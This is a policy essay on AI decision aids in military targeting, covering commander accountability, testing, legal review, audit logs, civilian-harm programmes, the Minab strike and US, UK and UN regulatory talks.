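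The result does not mean that the aid should decide alone. If an attack needed approval from both the officer and the aid, and their mistakes were independent, they would wrongly approve about one attack in 2,000. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because officers who see the aid's answer tend to make some of the same mistakes. The force would also reject more lawful attacks, but the law of war never obliges it to attack. A commander therefore breaks no rule on targeting by accepting the aid's rejection of an attack without understanding it, though accepting its approval that way may break one.

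It is much less clear what outperforming officers would mean when the task is to judge whether harm is excessive. Later events can show that a man was a civilian, but not that 12 deaths were too many. The developers would have to measure the aid against a panel of experts, who disagree, or against weights that someone had chosen. A good result would show that the aid followed the panel or the weights faithfully, but someone would still have to defend the panel's judgements or the choice of weights.

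The case for a human decision is therefore strongest for proportionality and weaker for questions of fact. Even with a perfect forecast of deaths, the commander would still have to decide whether the military advantage justified them. Supporters who would keep that decision human even if everyone accepted a common scale for weighing deaths against military advantage have to rely on the moral argument that someone must answer for the deaths.

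### When a reasonable commander trusts a wrong output

Suppose a commander uses a well-tested aid, has the staff check its data and finds independent evidence that supports its output, but the output is wrong and the attack kills a family. The commander has probably committed no crime, because someone who makes an honest and reasonable mistake lacks the intention or knowledge that war crimes require. The law would treat a mistake based on a trusted scout's false report in the same way.

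Software can repeat a known kind of error more often than a scout can. Suppose tests show that 10% of the names on a list are wrong, and an official orders staff to accept all 1,000 without further checks. An officer who approves one name can say that it was probably right, but the official knew that about 100 would be wrong, without knowing which. An inquiry that examined each strike separately might find 100 reasonable mistakes and miss the official's order that caused them.

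That decision looks like a failure to do everything feasible to verify the targets. It may also be a crime, but that is less certain. Accepting a known error rate could amount to recklessness, which was enough in the Galić case, even though it is not the same as intending to attack civilians. Woodcock warns that if lawyers automatically treat harm from known weaknesses in machine learning as system error, the law may offer no protection against that harm.

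Commanders can be criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. A program is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so this rule does not cover its mistakes. The duty to verify may apply to an officer who sets the threshold for a target list, since that officer helps plan the attacks. The duty is harder to apply to a contractor's engineer who never hears about any particular attack.

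The state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. A government cannot avoid this responsibility by blaming its supplier. But the rule helps a family only if there was a violation, and governments that excuse reasonable mistakes may deny that there was one.

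Investigators also have to judge the commander fairly when they already know the result. In *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, Broude and Levy (2019) tested lay people, legal experts and people with field experience for outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out.

A decision aid could make this bias harder to control. If a commander overrides a warning and civilians die, the warning will look obviously right afterwards, even if the previous 50 warnings were false alarms. A commander who follows a wrong recommendation can blame the software. Officers who expect investigators to be more forgiving when the mistake came from following the aid have a reason to follow it even when they have good grounds to doubt it.

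## Rules and procedures meant to preserve human judgement

The prospect of leniency for those who follow a decision aid is one of several pressures on human judgement. Governments, lawyers and campaigners have proposed measures to counter these pressures, from better testing to a ban on AI targeting. These measures address different failures, and several are binding on very few parties.

### Testing before use

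Testing can reveal that software works less well than its users believe. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, argues that armed forces are putting AI into use before anyone can test it reliably and independently. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that ordinary software meets its specification. Such proofs are hard to obtain for probabilistic systems, so developers rely mainly on simulations and trials, which cover only some of the conditions a tool will face. Data from one war may also be a poor test for another. The Maven detectors, for example, lost accuracy outside the desert.

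The law gives forces a reason to test decision aids, though no treaty prescribes how. Attack planners have to anticipate the effects of the means they use, which they can't do without knowing how a tool will perform. Human Rights Watch adds that withdrawing a bad system later is not a sufficient safeguard, because by then it has been tried out on real people. A force can reduce this danger by running a new tool alongside its existing staff for a few months and comparing the results without acting on the tool's output.

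An ordinary accuracy test would probably have missed the problem in Minab, where the record itself was wrong. A more useful test would cover the software, the display and the reviewers together. Before an exercise, the organizers could plant 20 outdated records among 1,000 target files and count how many of the 20 the commander approves. The force could repeat the test after every major update.

### Whether legal review reaches decision aids

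Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare they develop or acquire, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An autonomous weapon clearly needs such a review, but Blanchard and Bruun find it much less clear whether decision aids do, especially components such as a single piece of software. The ICRC argues that an aid built into a weapons platform is a "means" of warfare, and that an aid which influences how forces use their weapons is a "method". Under this reading, a system like Lavender or Maven would need a review. States have not yet addressed the question systematically.

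The ICRC's reading suits the Article's purpose, since software that chooses which houses go on a target list may endanger more civilians than a new fuze does. But a map or a spreadsheet also influences how forces use weapons, so States could limit the reading to tools that nominate targets, estimate civilian harm or recommend a means of attack.

The treaty duty to review weapons does not bind the United States, Israel or Iran, though the United States reviews weapons under its own policy. A review at the time of purchase can also go out of date quickly if someone later lowers the score threshold, adds a new source of data or replaces the language model. Lawyers could approve a tool only for the settings and regions in which the force has tested it, so that a change in either requires a new review. Even then, a review of the software would not reveal an outdated label in an intelligence agency's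 database.

### Records that let investigators reconstruct an attack

Records mainly help after the first mistake, when investigators need to know what went wrong. Blanchard and Bruun describe two obstacles that writers on autonomous weapons have long discussed. It may be impossible to explain how complex software produced its output, and many people, from designers to users, may have shaped the result. With a decision aid, the mistake may also have originated months before the attack, when a building first went on a list because of its score. States discussing autonomous weapons already broadly accept audit trails and clear chains of command as safeguards, and both would work for decision aids too.

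For each attack, a useful log would preserve what the reviewers saw:

- the software version, the threshold and the age of each source;
- every alert, and what the staff did about it;
- how long each reviewer had the file open, and any objection.

In the Minab case, such a log would show whether staff dismissed warnings about the file or wrongly assumed that Maven would warn them. A log can also show that a review has become a formality, for example if a team opens each file for nine seconds and rejects none in a month.

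Investigators also need to know who was hurt. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticizes Britain's Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, a force cannot check whether its estimates of harm were accurate, even if it logs every click.

Logging could make officers more careful because they know someone may read the record. It could also make them defer more to the software if they have to explain rejecting its advice but not accepting it. Requiring a short reason for both would remove some of the pressure to accept.

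### Time and authority to reject advice

Human Rights Watch wants forces to limit the speed and scale of their operations to what users can mentally cope with, so that users do not passively approve what the software recommends.

It also makes a legal argument that needs no new treaty. Which precautions are feasible depends on the circumstances, but a force should not be able to create time pressure and then use it as an excuse. If a force chooses an AI-enabled method that leaves too little time for verification, it remains responsible for the precautions it skipped. The argument is persuasive for a list of fixed targets on the first day of a war that the attacker chose to start. It is much weaker when the enemy has caused the urgency, as in an ambush. It is also limited as a safeguard because a court or inquiry would apply it only after the attack.

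Extra time achieves little if a junior analyst who doubts a target can only report the doubt to a superior. Forces could let any reviewer suspend a target on a fixed site until someone answers a specific question, such as when an analyst last looked at the building. A commander could still overrule the suspension, but only knowingly and on the record. Nobody has published a comparison of wartime staffs with and without such a power, so the case for it rests on reasoning and on experiments about how people respond to advice.

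Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 groups, call for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions", and for states to disclose what role AI plays in their use of force. The moratorium would last until states had guaranteed, among other things, reliable data, explainable systems and meaningful human control.

A moratorium would address the mass production of targets that officers described in Gaza, but the call for one binds no state. Its central phrase is also unclear, because people could disagree about whether a detector was the "basis" of a decision if an analyst used it to find a rocket launcher and then confirmed the launcher from separate evidence. In Minab, a moratorium might have slowed the campaign, but the false label came from a conventional database. Under a strict reading, the moratorium could also rule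 out software that removes a target from the list after comparing an old label with a new image.

### The American civilian harm programme

Some mistakes go unnoticed because nobody on the staff knows what to ask. An engineer may know that a substation feeds a pumping station, and a specialist in civilian harm may ask who has moved into a basement since the last census. The most ambitious attempt to bring such knowledge into military planning was the Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, launched in 2022.

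The Pentagon opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence as part of this effort. According to Allam, Wes Bryant, a senior adviser there, had been a targeting specialist in special operations, and Bryant's supervisor had worked on a strike team and as a UN war crimes investigator. People with such backgrounds can object to a planned attack and also suggest another way to attack the target. The programme also called for real-time maps of where civilians were.

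The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, before the Pentagon had fully implemented it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made "lethality" a top priority. According to more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, the administration also let lower-ranking officers authorize lethal force, broadened the categories of targets and fired inspectors general. With so many changes at once, it would be hard to attribute later civilian deaths to the loss of the programme alone.

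Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. This is plausible, particularly because no civilian harm specialist reviewed the site at Minab. But it is a judgement, and people who helped to build the programme have an interest in its reputation. The programme ended before anyone could compare commands with full teams to those without them.

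### Whether human approval would have prevented the Minab strike

Many proposals amount to requiring a person to approve each attack. That requirement would not have saved the school in Minab, where a chain of people had reportedly handled the file. If a file wrongly describes a building as part of a naval base, a conscientious officer who reads it and considers the law will still approve the strike.

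A hypothetical example shows why adding approvals helps so little. Suppose a staff has 1,000 target files, ten of which carry a wrong label because the building's use has changed. An officer who reads only the file spends three minutes per file and notices 2% of the wrong labels. Comparing the label with a current image takes another ten minutes per file and reveals 80% of them. Suppose also that nine of the ten wrong labels are among 300 files that have gone two years without a review.

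| Procedure | Wrong labels caught, out of 10 | Staff hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| One officer approves from the file | 0.2 | 50 |
| Three officers approve from the same file | 0.6 | 150 |
| One officer approves, with a current image for every target | 8.0 | 217 |
| One officer approves, with a current image for the 300 old files | 7.3 | 100 |

Checking images for the old files catches about twelve times as many errors as three approvals do, in two-thirds of the time. The calculation overstates how many errors the three officers would catch, because it assumes that each has an independent chance of noticing the problem. In practice, the second officer may relax after seeing the first one's signature.

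A force could build this check into its system by giving each file an expiry date. A target would drop off the list unless somebody confirmed it from new evidence. Unlike the alerts that staff reportedly ignored before Minab, an expiry date would stop the attack if nobody acted. Staff in a hurry might still renew files without looking, so the system should require them to attach the new image. The rule would also have needed linked databases, since the analyst's 2019 note about the school never reached the main one.

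Human approval still matters for judging whether the expected harm is excessive, and it makes someone answerable for the attack. But if the rules don't also require the approver to have evidence, a person can approve an attack without any.

### The military case against slow controls

Armed forces adopt decision aids partly because slow decisions can also do harm. If a crew is firing a rocket at a town every four minutes, a second review that takes 20 minutes allows five more rockets. Soldiers under fire may die while they wait for a legal review, and a launcher that could have been destroyed in an empty field may move in among houses.

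Slower staff work is not necessarily more thoughtful. Blanchard and Bruun write that decision aids are meant to make human decisions better, faster and more consistent. A rule that requires analysts to go back to reading all the intelligence themselves could make their reviews worse.

Rigid rules can also fail to preserve judgement. A minimum of ten minutes per target would be far too long for an incoming missile and far too short for a flat in a crowded block. Staff who think a rule is pointless will probably find a way to satisfy it on paper. Commanders may also worry that an enemy who ignores such rules will act first. That is a reason to keep the rules quick to apply, but a force must still obey the law.

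These objections are strongest for moving targets and for self-defence, and they hardly apply to a building that has stood for decades. A force could therefore set strict conditions for fixed targets on planned lists and lighter ones for urgent attacks. The difficulty is stopping staff from labelling ordinary targets as urgent, which is one more reason to log how often they do so.

### American and British policy

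The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Pentagon directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces receive them.

The directive covers weapon systems, including some software that finds or ranks targets as part of a weapon. It was not written for a separate platform that builds target lists for a whole command, so most of what Maven does seems to fall outside it. The directive also leaves officials to interpret "appropriate" case by case. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Updating that term alone would do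 little for decision aids, since a person's approval would still keep them out of the category.

Congress could set firmer limits by passing a law, which would be harder to undo than a Pentagon policy, as the fate of the civilian harm programme suggests. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) reported in July that senators were taking steps to regulate and restrict how the Pentagon develops and uses AI, but found important gaps in the protection this would give civilians. A law requiring human approval would protect few people unless it also required current evidence and enough staff.

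In 2025 British forces tested Project ASGARD, a prototype digital targeting system, during a NATO exercise in Estonia. According to Human Rights Watch, they presented it as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes and to double the army's lethality. Overton raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties in Britain's plans. Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, so unlike the United States it has a treaty duty to review new means and methods of warfare. That duty covers ASGARD under the ICRC's interpretation.

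### The talks on autonomous weapons

The longest-running international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on such weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers the technology. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

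Russia also refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The states instead agreed that a group of government experts would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only afterwards whether the text should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the result as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

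Even a binding agreement might not cover decision aids, because the expert group deals only with autonomous weapons. A ban on those weapons could give developers a reason to add an approval button and call the product a decision aid. Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, used broader language, telling the UN Security Council on 24 November that no "weapon, technology or method of war" should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. "Technology" could include software that only advises, though the speech is not binding.

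### Where states could discuss decision aids

In June 2026, states, campaigners and others met in Geneva for informal exchanges on military AI under UN General Assembly resolution 80/58. The exchanges were much broader in subject than the weapons talks, and Human Rights Watch used its briefing to focus attention on decisions to use force. It criticized earlier declarations and summits for abstract language about "responsibility", which can obscure what the law already requires. It asked states to develop shared good practice for testing, legal review, auditing and reviewing attacks afterwards. Informal exchanges cannot bind anyone, but they could help states agree on what a competent test or a useful log contains.

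Blanchard and Bruun compared the ways states could take up the subject when no international forum was dedicated to it:

- Add decision aids to the talks on autonomous weapons. Diplomats there have spent more than a decade on how people control machines. But the talks avoid singling out any technology, so they could neglect problems particular to AI, such as training data. Decision aids also do far more kinds of work than autonomous weapons, which operate only while forces are carrying out an attack.
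- Create a separate process. It could draw on experience with AI in medicine and policing and examine the effects of mass surveillance on human rights. It would need time, money and expertise, and its rules might conflict with those for autonomous weapons. A Patriot battery could fall under one set in manual mode and the other in automatic mode.
- Treat decision aids as part of military AI in general. This would be flexible, but the results would probably be too vague to reduce particular risks.

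The study describes all three as defensible and recommends that states consider a dedicated process. The outcome in Geneva strengthens the case for one. The expert group now has two years to produce a text on autonomous weapons by consensus, and adding a larger subject would give any state that wants to delay more to argue about. A separate process could begin with questions that the weapons talks have barely addressed, such as how far a commander may rely on a machine's estimate when judging whether an attack is lawful.
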